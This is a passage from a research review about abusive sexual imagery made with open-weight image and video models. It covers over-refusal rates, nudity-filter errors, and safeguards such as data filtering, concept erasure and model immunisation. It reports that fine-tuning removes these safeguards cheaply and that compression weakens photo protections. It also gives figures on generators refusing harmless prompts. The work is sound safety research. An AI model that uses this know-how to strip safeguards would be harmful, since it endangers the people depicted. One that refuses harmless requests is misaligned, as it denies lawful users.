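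*World Simulator* (Cole and Grierson, 2026) describes a video installation that needed open weights for a different reason. The artists wanted to put scenes from *Boys in the Sand*, a 1971 gay erotic film, through a video model, and expected hosted services to refuse. They used Alibaba's Wan 2.1, which accepted the clips but turned the bodies into kitchen appliances and odd architecture. The artists wanted this failure and encouraged it by running the model for only one to five steps and picking the best results, so the work doesn't test what Wan can depict. It does illustrate that open weights remove a company's refusal but don't supply what the training data left out. People turn to model variants for that missing content.

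Nobody has counted how many people use local models for lawful adult work. Most of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled did not depict identifiable people, so much of the sexual material on Civitai presumably shows invented adults. But someone can combine a general sexual variant with a photo of a real person, so its download count is weak evidence of how people intended to use it.

Queer artists disagree about whether they want these tools at all. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) examines how and why some of them resist generative AI. An artist can object to a filter that treats queer bodies as indecent and also want nothing to do with the model behind it.

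### Harmless requests refused

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often image generators refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They used a language model to write the prompts, checked samples by hand and paired most prompts with a harmful version. The results for sexual content are below.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
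| Imagen 3, hosted by Google | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, hosted, on its strictest setting | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's interface for developers | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a local filter | 7.5% | 16.5% |

These rates apply to borderline requests, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. An ordinary user would meet far fewer refusals. The systems are also old now, and companies change their filters. Still, the local filter interfered least with lawful users and gave very little protection to the people a user might depict.

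Across all nine subjects in the test, systems that stopped more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be a perfect match). Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. But in their results, DALL-E 3 stopped nearly as many harmful sexual prompts as Imagen 3 while refusing half as many harmless ones, which suggests that part of the trade-off is avoidable. They credit DALL-E 3's use of a language model to check prompts, because it can take context into account.

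Restrictions also hamper medical and educational uses, though the evidence is thin. In the summer of 2024 Papazova, Hasan and Khorikian-Ghazari (2025), in *Biased AI generated images of mental illness*, tried six plain psychiatric prompts on three hosted services. DALL-E 3 refused to depict a person with a severe mental illness, and Microsoft Designer refused to depict a realistic psychiatric ward. Midjourney refused nothing but produced the most stigmatising images, and its pictures of an incident in a mental health institution looked like scenes from a horror film. A teacher who needed accurate pictures could not have relied on any of the three.

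### Nudity filters and their mistakes

Another kind of filter examines the finished picture. Riccio, Curto and colleagues tested three publicly available filters of this kind on two collections of art and one of pornography in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024). One art collection held 143 contemporary works that online platforms had censored, and the other held 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt.

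| Filter | Censored contemporary art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The researchers counted every artwork as safe, so each flag in the first two columns is a false positive. Someone with a stricter view of art would find fewer mistakes. The filter with the fewest false positives also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, which suggests that it was more permissive rather than better at telling art from pornography. NudeNet and Private Detector wrongly flagged female nudes more often than male ones. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found a similar bias in everyday scenes with clothed people.

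There is less data on how filters treat queer subjects. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where four queer participants with technical backgrounds examined image moderation. They argued that filters flag queer bodies regardless of context, which particularly hurts drag performers and transgender artists. Their claim is worth testing properly, but they were discussing a hypothetical system, so the workshop can't provide an error rate.

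Safety filters also make errors that have nothing to do with bodies. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (2024) reports that a filter flagged up to 60% of the pictures generated for a collection of surface textures. Almost every prompt containing the word "paisley" produced at least one flagged picture out of five.

### When most users are innocent

A filter with a low error rate can still block many more lawful pictures than abusive ones, because lawful pictures are far more common. Suppose people make a million pictures with a general image model, and 1,000 of them are NCII. The quantities below are invented, but the rates for explicit pictures and for art are close to NudeNet's.

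| Kind of picture | Number made | Share blocked | Number blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCII | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Explicit pictures of invented adults | 50,000 | 95% | 47,500 |
| Nudes in art and medical drawings | 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 |
| Everything else | 929,000 | 0.5% | 4,645 |

The filter blocks 53,745 lawful pictures, about 57 for each abusive one. Most of these are explicit pictures, which the filter correctly identifies, but it cannot determine whether they depict a real person who objects. Without the explicit pictures, it would wrongly block less than 0.7% of lawful ones, but these would still outnumber the abusive ones by more than six to one. Artists and medical illustrators would also have pictures blocked at 16 times the rate of other users, a difference the average does not show.

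If $p$ is the share of all pictures that are abusive, $s$ the share of those that the filter blocks, and $f$ the share of lawful pictures it blocks, then

$$\text{abusive share of blocked pictures} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.1% and the answer is 1.7%. If $p$ were 10%, as it might be on a service that attracts abusers, the same $s$ and $f$ would give 66%. A strict filter is therefore much easier to justify on a nudification website than in general drawing software.

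Real data show the same effect in a milder form. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which introduced a collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and pictures, checked an image filter by hand and found that only 31.5% of the pictures the filter flagged were unsafe. The filter also missed about 70% of the unsafe ones. Stable Diffusion's own filter blacked out only 1.76% of the pictures made for *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), but that was 4,620 pictures, including some for the term "System Clock".

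A wrongly blocked picture matters less when the user can immediately override the filter. If a filter on a home computer were compulsory, the user would have no remedy unless they could appeal, and an appeal would mean showing a private picture to someone else.

### What researchers do with the weights

Researchers can test a hosted model's outputs, but with the weights they can also examine its inner workings, attack it more thoroughly and try to repair it. Lee and colleagues cite studies that used open models to find weaknesses in safeguards and develop safer ways to fine-tune. In *OVERT*, Cheng and colleagues could explain how Stable Diffusion's filter compares a picture with a list of unsafe concepts, but could only speculate about why DALL-E 3 refused more in ChatGPT than through the developers' interface. Riccio and colleagues had to use public filters as stand-ins for those of social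 media companies, so the error rates they measured may not apply to Instagram.

Open training data can help people, as open weights can. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts how a researcher found thousands of child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public set of links to pictures and their captions, which led to its withdrawal in December 2023. The early Stable Diffusion models were trained on data from that set. The researcher needed access to the data to find the images and could not have done the same search with only the models' weights.

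For some purposes, giving researchers access under agreement and keeping the weights from everyone else would work better than a public release. Before releasing its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs had the firm Cinder test early, intermediate and final versions with nearly 4,000 prompts aimed at NCII and AI-CSAM. The public never gets to compare unfinished versions. But the company chose the tester and published the summary, and the tests did not cover what happens after someone fine-tunes the model. Because the weights are public, an independent group can investigate that without asking permission. Cinder could also run the same tests on competitors' models because those were open too.

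Requiring researchers to sign an agreement before using a model would suit a well-known laboratory better than a doctoral student with an awkward question. An independent body could decide who gets access, which would reduce a company's power to exclude critics, but other researchers would still need access later to check the results. Models that are already public will remain available for basic research even if newer ones are restricted, so the main loss would be what researchers could learn about those.

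CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on advanced general-purpose AI, proposes a compromise in which developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. It concedes that studies of the economic benefits of open-weight models are limited, and it infers those benefits from research on open-source software. Claims about safety uses can have equally little support. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a security executive and a terrorism researcher mention work on cybersecurity and simulated attacks, but they give no figures and are discussing text models.

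### Keeping the gains without the abuse

Hardly any of these gains depend on being able to make sexual images of real people without their consent. A therapist can keep records private, an illustrator can mix styles and a researcher can study a network's inner workings with a model that is bad at making such images. Black Forest Labs cites its own models as proof. It reports that they showed less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities to NCII and AI-CSAM as other leading open-weight models, and they remain popular. This argument is convincing for most lawful users, but safeguards can't directly separate images by consent, so they rely on other features and block some lawful uses too.

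Black Forest Labs filters several categories of nudity and pornography out of its training data. This doesn't affect the therapist or most illustrators, but it does restrict a life-drawing teacher or someone making erotic art. A narrower filter is hard to design because, as the company notes, people can combine separately lawful features into an unlawful picture. A model that can depict both naked adults and a particular clothed person could combine the two into NCII. Removing the ability to reproduce a person's face would instead burden people who edit their own photos. For AI-CSAM, a developer could keep adult nudity and filter out children, but Creţu, Kireev and colleagues show in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current detection methods can't find every child in a dataset. Filtering out children would also make the model less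 useful for family pictures and children's books.

Rules that depend on context come closer to separating the two. *Moderator* (2024) describes a prototype that lets an administrator restrict a subject only in chosen circumstances instead of banning it altogether. That suits a school or company that controls its own copy of a model. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* recommends going further by basing moderation on consent and letting adults opt in to fewer restrictions. A hosted service could at least require proof that a photo shows the account holder. A program at home could require the same proof, but its user controls the program and could bypass the check.

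Harmful uses are easiest to separate from lawful ones on model-sharing sites, where an adapter's name, description and sample pictures often reveal its purpose. Removing sexual adapters of real people has almost no effect on illustrators, therapists and safety researchers, and it leaves erotic art about invented adults alone. But an abuser with a general model and one photograph may not need an adapter. To protect that abuser's target, the model itself would have to restrict nudity or likenesses more broadly, and most of the burden would fall on adults with lawful uses for them.

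## Experiments on safeguards built into models and local software

A restriction built into a model protects the person in a photo only if it survives on a computer that someone else controls. Researchers have tested filters for finished pictures, data filtering, concept erasure and training that is meant to make later fine-tuning fail. Creţu and colleagues suggest judging such safeguards by how long a misuser would need to succeed. In simplified form,

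$$T = t_1 + t_2 Q$$

where $t_1$ is the time it takes to alter the model, $t_2$ the time to make and check one picture, and $Q$ the number of pictures needed for a 95% chance of getting the one wanted. A hosted service can do well by raising $Q$, because the company can notice someone who keeps trying. Nobody counts attempts on a home computer, so the developer of an open-weight model mainly needs to raise $t_1$. The target they propose is an effort comparable to training a model from scratch, which cost about 600,000 dollars for the first Stable Diffusion.

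### Filters that check the finished picture

Stable Diffusion came with an undocumented output filter in 2022, but its code was public, and *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out the steps. Once the model has made a picture, a second network called CLIP turns it into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. The filter holds ready-made embeddings of 17 unwanted concepts and compares the picture's embedding $v$ with each concept's embedding $c$ by cosine similarity:

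$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v \cdot c}{\|v\|\,\|c\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, a picture at (3, 4) and a concept at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same picture and a concept at (4, −3) would score 0. Each concept has its own threshold, and the software discards a picture if its score exceeds any of them. If a picture is close to one of a group of "special care" concepts, the software makes the filter stricter by lowering the other thresholds. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes Q16, another widely used filter, which works similarly but turns the similarities into probabilities.

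The Stable Diffusion filter does poorly as a general test for unsafe images. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 AI-made images as safe or unsafe. The filter's labels matched theirs on 59.0% of the images, while a moderation API's matched on 89.2%. The comparison is probably unfair to the filter, which looks for sexual content and would miss a picture of a beheading. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images. The average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was close to 0.8 out of 1 for sexual images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Some classifiers trained only on real photographs also did worse on AI-made images.

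Better checking may reduce privacy, because a moderation API usually runs on a company's servers. A home user who relied on one would have to send it the pictures that a local model keeps private. Qu and colleagues released an open-source classifier that did better than older ones on five outside datasets, so a careful user doesn't have to depend on a company or the 2022 filter.

All these filters sit outside the model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think they are worth releasing with a model but say users can trivially disable them. They help a user who wants them, but $t_1$ is practically zero for a user who means harm, so the filters don't protect the person depicted.

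*HOSE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, calls both output filters and data cleaning "surface-level patches". The description seems right for filters but too harsh for data cleaning, which changes what the weights contain and leaves the user nothing to switch off.

### Leaving pictures out of the training data

Developers filter training data by scoring every picture with a classifier and removing those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold or a more aggressive classifier catches more unwanted pictures but also removes more harmless ones. Creţu and colleagues measured this trade-off for pictures of children, which a developer might leave out to prevent AI-CSAM. They tested more than 20 detection methods on nearly 10,000 captioned pictures of people. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

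| What the detector examined | Pictures of children missed, out of 1,675 | Other pictures wrongly removed, out of 8,262 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 690 | 487 |
| Picture only | 203 | 901 |
| Picture and caption | 102 | 2,892 |

Moving from the second method to the third catches 101 more pictures of children but loses 1,991 other pictures, about 20 for each extra one caught. Even the third method misses 6% of the pictures of children. In a dataset of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, it would leave about 8.5 million of those in. Checking is also slow. Eight data-centre graphics cards took more than nine days to check 34 million pictures, and at that rate they would need almost a year and a half to check two billion. A large company can afford that much computing, but probably not a university group.

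The LAION-5B dataset, released in March 2022, contained links to child abuse images even though its makers had searched for such material before release, using digital fingerprints of known images and suspicious keywords. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links, fewer than one in a million of the dataset's more than five billion entries. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them. A cleaned version followed in August 2024, but models had already been trained on the original. Removing the links matters a great deal to the children in the pictures, but it would not stop a model from generating abuse images by combining other things it has learned.

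Creţu and colleagues tested that kind of combination with a lawful substitute, a child wearing glasses. They trained models from scratch on two datasets, with and without the pictures their detector had flagged, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the combination harder to produce, and the children pictured looked six to eight years older on average. But even with filtering, 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of success with one dataset, and nine did with the larger one.

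If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$, so needing 12 attempts means that nearly a quarter of them succeed. A filter that cut the success rate to 1% would raise the number needed to 299. A hosted service could easily detect that many attempts, but a good home computer can make them in about 20 minutes, at four seconds a picture. Less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single graphics card also removed nearly all the protection from filtering.

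Even perfect detection of children in training images would not solve this. To simulate it, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training images could not have included the character. No prompt they tried produced it, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and "no protection to open-weight models".

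"No protection" is too strong a claim to apply to everyone, because the test assumes someone willing and able to fine-tune a model. Many of the people who ask strangers for fakes on request boards seem to be neither. Kamachee and colleagues defend filtering on this ground, since a misuser must first add the missing ability to the model. The study filtered out images of children, not nudity, so its detection rates don't apply to the nudity filters that matter most for adult NCII.

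Research on text models also gives some reason for caution. Casper and colleagues report that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data can hold up well under later training, but filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Nudity seems closer to toxic language, because a model that already draws people well has little left to learn to produce it.

Filtering also had side effects. On one dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing a playground. On both datasets, the mothers in its pictures looked older. A gentler filter fixed some of these problems but caused others. The researchers expect larger datasets to make such subjects easier to draw again, but not to remove the bias in how they look.

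### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure is much cheaper than filtering because it starts from a finished model. A standard method from 2023, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only a written description of the unwanted concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and has it predict the noise in a picture $x_t$ twice, once with the concept $c$ as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture. ESD then trains the new model to go the other way. Its training objective is to minimise

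$$\left\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \Big( \epsilon_0(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_0(x_t, t)] \Big) \right\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen model's prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the new model's and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that for one pixel the frozen model predicts 0.5 without the concept and 0.7 with it. If $\eta$ is 1, the new model learns to predict 0.3. Asking for the concept now steers the picture away from it.

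Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared 11 methods of this general kind on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used prompts that call for nudity, violence and other harmful content, and two automatic classifiers judged the pictures. All scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The last two columns show how well safety survived further training of the whole model or a LoRA adapter on harmless pictures.

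| Method | Safety | Follows harmless prompts | Picture quality | Safety kept after full fine-tuning | Safety kept after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| RECE | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MACE | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SalUn | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| EraseDiff | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

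EraseDiff is very safe partly because it severely degrades the model's output. ESD and RECE reduce quality only a little but leave some harmful output, with a harmfulness score of about 6 out of 100. MACE is perhaps the best compromise for someone who uses the model as released. Scores in the quality column are relative to the other methods, so 0.05 means close to the worst of the group, not 5% of the original quality.

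The last two columns are useful only as a ranking. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.5 when fine-tuning changes nothing and could reach 1.00 only if harmful output fell steeply, yet SalUn scores 1.00 even though it produced almost no harmful output before fine-tuning. Classifier errors are a smaller problem. Compared with the majority judgment of three people on 250 images, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones.

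The ranking does support an earlier finding in *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) that fine-tuning a model on harmless, unrelated pictures can bring back a concept its developer had erased. An illustrator who teaches a model a new style could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident, and might not notice because picture quality usually improves. Most of the methods held up better when Alam and colleagues used LoRA, which is how most people customise a model at home. Their test prompts asked for harmful content, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the illustrator would get nude pictures without asking for them.

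Someone who sets out to restore an erased concept can do more than someone who revives it by accident. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an attack that reversed leading erasure methods, and proposes a new method that resisted this attack better.

### Making a model resist fine-tuning

Some researchers try to "immunise" a model, altering its weights before release so that later training on unwanted pictures fails. In Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, this works by alternating two kinds of training step. One kind is ordinary training on harmless pictures, to keep the model useful. The other uses examples of the unwanted concept, $x_m$ with captions $c_m$, and minimises

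$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_m, c_m, t) - \epsilon\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_j \text{MSE}(z_j, n_j)$$

The first term is the normal training error with a minus sign, so the model gets worse at producing the unwanted pictures. Fine-tuning might still rebuild the ability from any useful traces left in the network's inner layers. The second term therefore pushes the activity $z_j$ of each layer $j$ towards random noise $n_j$ when the model processes such pictures, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

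Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornography, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared it with ESD and with IMMA, an earlier immunisation method. A model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style relearned it within 100 training steps. GIFT blocked the style until about step 600, after which the model could produce near-copies of the pictures used in the attack but not a new subject in that style. IMMA blocked it throughout but badly damaged the model's ability to draw and learn other things. In the pornography test, the model protected by GIFT still produced noise or failed pictures after 2,500 steps, but it could learn harmless subjects.

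Kamachee and colleagues cite this result as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps". But 2,500 was the last of three points at which Abdalla and colleagues checked the method, so it might fail at 3,000 steps or hold for far longer. At the speeds that Creţu and colleagues report for two kinds of fine-tuning, 2,500 steps would also take only between about eight minutes and an hour on one data-centre card. The pornography test used only 40 pictures, the same ones for building the defence and attacking it.

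GIFT also needs a representative set of the pictures it is meant to block. A developer can assemble one for adult pornography but can't lawfully collect child abuse images, so applying the method to AI-CSAM would require substitutes. ESD avoids this problem because it works from text. Abdalla and colleagues immunised each model against only one concept and say that more sophisticated attacks might get round GIFT.

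A broader test appeared in November 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, examined four immunisation methods, mostly on artists' styles and image classification. For styles, their score is the percentage by which immunisation reduces a fine-tuned model's similarity to the style:

$$\text{protection} = \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{immunised}}}{U_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

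If fine-tuning brings the original model to a similarity of 0.80 and the immunised one to 0.64, the protection score is 20. The two main methods scored between 18 and 40 under the conditions their designers had planned for. Even unrelated pictures have some similarity, so a method can score below 100 and still block a style, and in the published samples the style had visibly gone. When the attack differed modestly from the one the designers had simulated, the methods lost much or all of their protection. One fell from an average of 21 to −5, meaning that the immunised models learned the styles better than the original models did.

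Planning for some of these differences did not restore the protection. Li and colleagues argue that each method protected against a particular attack rather than the unwanted ability itself. GIFT, which they did not test, may avoid this weakness because it doesn't simulate a particular attacker, but that remains uncertain until someone tries the same variations on it.

Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous". In published results, removing safeguards from image models still takes only minutes or hours on one graphics card, far less computation than training a model.

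### What developers test and disclose

Developers could run such tests on their own models before release, but few say they do. Kamachee and colleagues read the English-language technical reports for the ten popular open-weight video models they studied and looked for five kinds of measures against NCII.

| Measure | Models whose developers mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Filtering or curating training data | 4 |
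| Safety fine-tuning, unlearning or resistance to tampering | 1 |
| Evaluating the model for such content | 1 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A licence term on NCII | 5 |

Most mentions of technical measures were shorter than a paragraph. The developers of LTX-Video and SeedVR2 mentioned none of the five measures. No developer reported testing a model after harmful fine-tuning, although altered versions account for much of the misuse. Licence terms, the most common measure, take the least effort to write and are among the hardest to enforce.

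The researchers wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had done some filtering and evaluation. Developers that said nothing may still have taken precautions, and reports in Chinese may say more. Without details, outsiders can't tell why Wan still appealed to people making sexual videos after Alibaba filtered its training data, or whether another developer could do better.

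Black Forest Labs discloses the most of the ten. In its February 2026 account, the company says it filtered its data, then fine-tuned its models in several rounds to suppress unwanted output from both written prompts and uploaded photos. It also worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images. The fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The small models meant for home computers had the fewest vulnerabilities.

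These figures are all relative to the worst performer in the test, whose failure rate the company doesn't give in its text. If that model failed on half of the roughly 3,800 prompts, a model with a tenth as many failures would still fail on about 190. If it failed on a tenth, the number would be about 38. The company adds that normal moderation could remove nearly all remaining vulnerabilities, but someone misusing a model at home won't run that moderation.

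The company did not test fine-tuning, but it expects that its safeguards will make misuse require more skill, data and computing. That is plausible for a model that never learned much about nudity, but the experiments on other models suggest the extra effort may be small.

A staged release would give users more freedom at each step and test the model's safeguards while the developer can still intervene. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that after a hosted trial, the developer could let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. This would show what customers try to teach the model and whether the safeguards survive. The developer could then publish some of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own machines.

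Letting customers fine-tune the model matters most here, because it exposes the failure that ordinary testing misses. But it also lets the developer see customers' training pictures, which may be private family photos or unpublished art. Running such a service costs money, and the researchers acknowledge that staged release would burden small developers and academics more than large companies. An abuser can also wait until the weights are released before misusing the model.

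### From the laboratory to the home

Laboratory tests are better evidence that a safeguard can fail than of how many people it would stop. The attackers in these papers are researchers who know how the models work. None of the studies tested how many ordinary people, given a computer, a model and a few hours, could get past a safeguard. Such a trial could be lawful and harmless if the forbidden subject were, for example, a cartoon character, and it would come much closer to measuring the share of casual users a safeguard stops.

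Most experiments also use old models, the 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, because they are small and well understood and take little computing power to train. Alam and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure in later versions and in FLUX, so the problem is probably general. Video is a bigger gap, since most of the research has been on still images, though Kamachee and colleagues note that the same erasure methods should apply to video models.

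Researchers keep these experiments legal by using substitutes such as glasses, Pokémon and Van Gogh, but the results may not carry over exactly to abuse material. Creţu and colleagues point out that abuse material is more complex than an image of a child with glasses and may be harder for a model to produce. The results may also differ because abusers want particular things, such as a recognisable victim. In their experiment, filtering the training data made no significant difference to how well a model could learn one real child's likeness, which suggests that filtering may not protect a specific person.

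Most of the work of defeating a safeguard also falls on whoever does it first. If a skilled person spends 40 hours on it and 10,000 people then download the altered model, the work averages about 14 seconds per user. A safeguard that looks strong when a researcher attacks it alone may therefore barely slow a casual user who can find someone else's altered copy. It may slow that user much more if model-sharing sites remove such copies quickly.

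## Tests of tools that protect the people in the pictures

Tools meant for people who might appear in abusive images protect a photo before it goes online, check pictures on a phone, or help find and remove images that someone has posted. They differ most in whether they can do anything about an image that never leaves its maker's computer.

| Tool | Who does the work | What it can stop | Effect on an image that never leaves the maker's computer |
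|---|---|---|---|
| Protective perturbation | The person depicted, before posting each photo | Making, if the maker starts from a protected photo | May prevent it |
| Nudity detection on a child's device | Phone companies, and adults who must prove their age | Taking, viewing and sending on that device | None if the maker uses an unfiltered device |
| Hash matching | The person depicted, then participating sites | Sharing of known images | None |
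| Takedown request | The person depicted, then the site | Further sharing | None |
| Watermark or detector | The developer, or whoever checks the picture | Neither making nor sharing, though it may expose a fake | None |

### Changing a photo so that a model fails

A protective perturbation is the only one of these tools that could stop a stranger from making a fake in private. The software searches for a change $\delta$ to a photo $x$ that makes a model fail as badly as possible, but limits how far it may move each colour value:

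$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

$L$ measures the model's failure and $\epsilon$ is the limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with a limit of 12, a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 88 and 112. The software runs a copy of the model on the photo, works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase $L$, and moves it slightly in that direction:

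$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clip pulls back any value that has moved too far. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) repeat this step 1,000 times for each photo.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A colour picture 512 pixels square has 786,432 colour values. If a model were equally sensitive to each, random noise would mostly cancel out, and its typical effect would grow only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 887 here. Optimised changes all push the same way, so their effect would be about 887 times larger than that of random noise of the same size. But they are fitted to one model and one exact set of pixels, so using a different model or resizing the picture can ruin the effect.

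Three well-known protective tools date from 2023. Glaze protects artists' styles from imitation. PhotoGuard protects photos from editing, in one version by making the model encode the photo as if it were plain grey. Anti-DreamBooth aims to stop someone from fine-tuning a model on a person's photos. Such tools can work very well against the model they were designed for, but Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six protections, including PhotoGuard, on 2,100 edits and found that they transferred poorly to other models. They also report that Robert Hönig and others had found that simple processing weakened Glaze. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) calls existing protections against fine-tuning "largely ineffective" once someone has cleaned the images.

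### Protection against newer models

Newer editing models need only one photo and a written instruction. As they build the new picture patch by patch, they divide a fixed amount of "attention" among the instruction, the unfinished picture and the original photo:

$$a_{\text{text}} + a_{\text{new}} + a_{\text{photo}} = 1$$

DeContext, an earlier protection, tries to lower $a_{\text{photo}}$ so that the model takes less from the photo. But if the photo's share falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the other two shares gain a total of 0.3, and the model may follow the instruction more freely. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead push $a_{\text{photo}}$ towards 1, which makes the model copy the photo rather than edit it. On one model, lowering the photo's share in the early layers barely changed the rate of successful edits (80.7%, against 81.6% without protection), while raising it cut the rate to 5.1%.

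*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) spreads the model's attention evenly over the photo, so the model can't isolate the details needed for an edit. Both teams used AI judges to decide whether an edit had succeeded, and the averages below come from their figures.

| Protection | Models | Successful edits, unprotected | Successful edits, protected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit | 81% | 81% | Abdel Magid and colleagues |
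| Copying as Defense | FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit | 81% | 24% | Abdel Magid and colleagues |
| PhotoGuard | FLUX.2 | 81% | 12% | Grebe and colleagues |
| VETO | FLUX.2 | 81% | 3% | Grebe and colleagues |

PhotoGuard did nothing in one study and stopped most edits in the other, although both let it change each colour value by at most 12. The studies used different pictures, settings and models, so it is hard to say why the results differed. Someone who posts a protected photo can't know which result will apply to them.

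VETO has the most encouraging result, partly because it needed a limit of only 4. Protection made for a compressed copy of FLUX.2 also kept the share of edits that succeeded between 1% and 6% on the full-precision model, on two versions with LoRA adapters and on a smaller model from the same family. Many people at home run variants like these. With a limit of 12, one protected photo could resist both FLUX.2 and FIBO Edit.

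### After a screenshot or an upload

Photos are usually altered after their owners post them, and cropping or compression could greatly weaken VETO's protection. Grebe and colleagues therefore also made a sturdier version with a limit of 8. On unprocessed photos, it cut successful edits to 3% of the unprotected rate. After the photos were compressed and resized to imitate what social media platforms do to uploads, edits succeeded at 55% of the unprotected rate, or roughly 45% of the time.

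An attacker can also choose among several photos. If someone had ten protected photos online and the protection on each had an independent 45% chance of failing, the chance that it would hold on all ten would be about 0.3%. If even one old photo were unprotected, the attacker could use that instead.

*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested portrait protections on 100 celebrity photos. It compared edits of protected photos with edits of the originals on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so lower scores indicate better protection. DF-RAP, a protection designed to survive compression by social networks, scored 0.51 at first but 0.88 after combined compression and shrinking. FaceLock held up much better, rising only from 0.52 to 0.60. Scores for four protections against software that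 makes a portrait appear to speak rose from about 0.5 to between 0.65 and 0.71. Even a screenshot taken for innocent reasons may weaken protection, and Sun and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security".

Some developers report better results. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its protection withstands blurring, compression and resizing. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) describes a protection tool whose training includes light image processing, and *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports that its protection withstands a stronger form of cleaning, up to a point. These developers tested their own methods, and Glaze's record is a reason to wait for independent tests.

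### Tests on fake nudes

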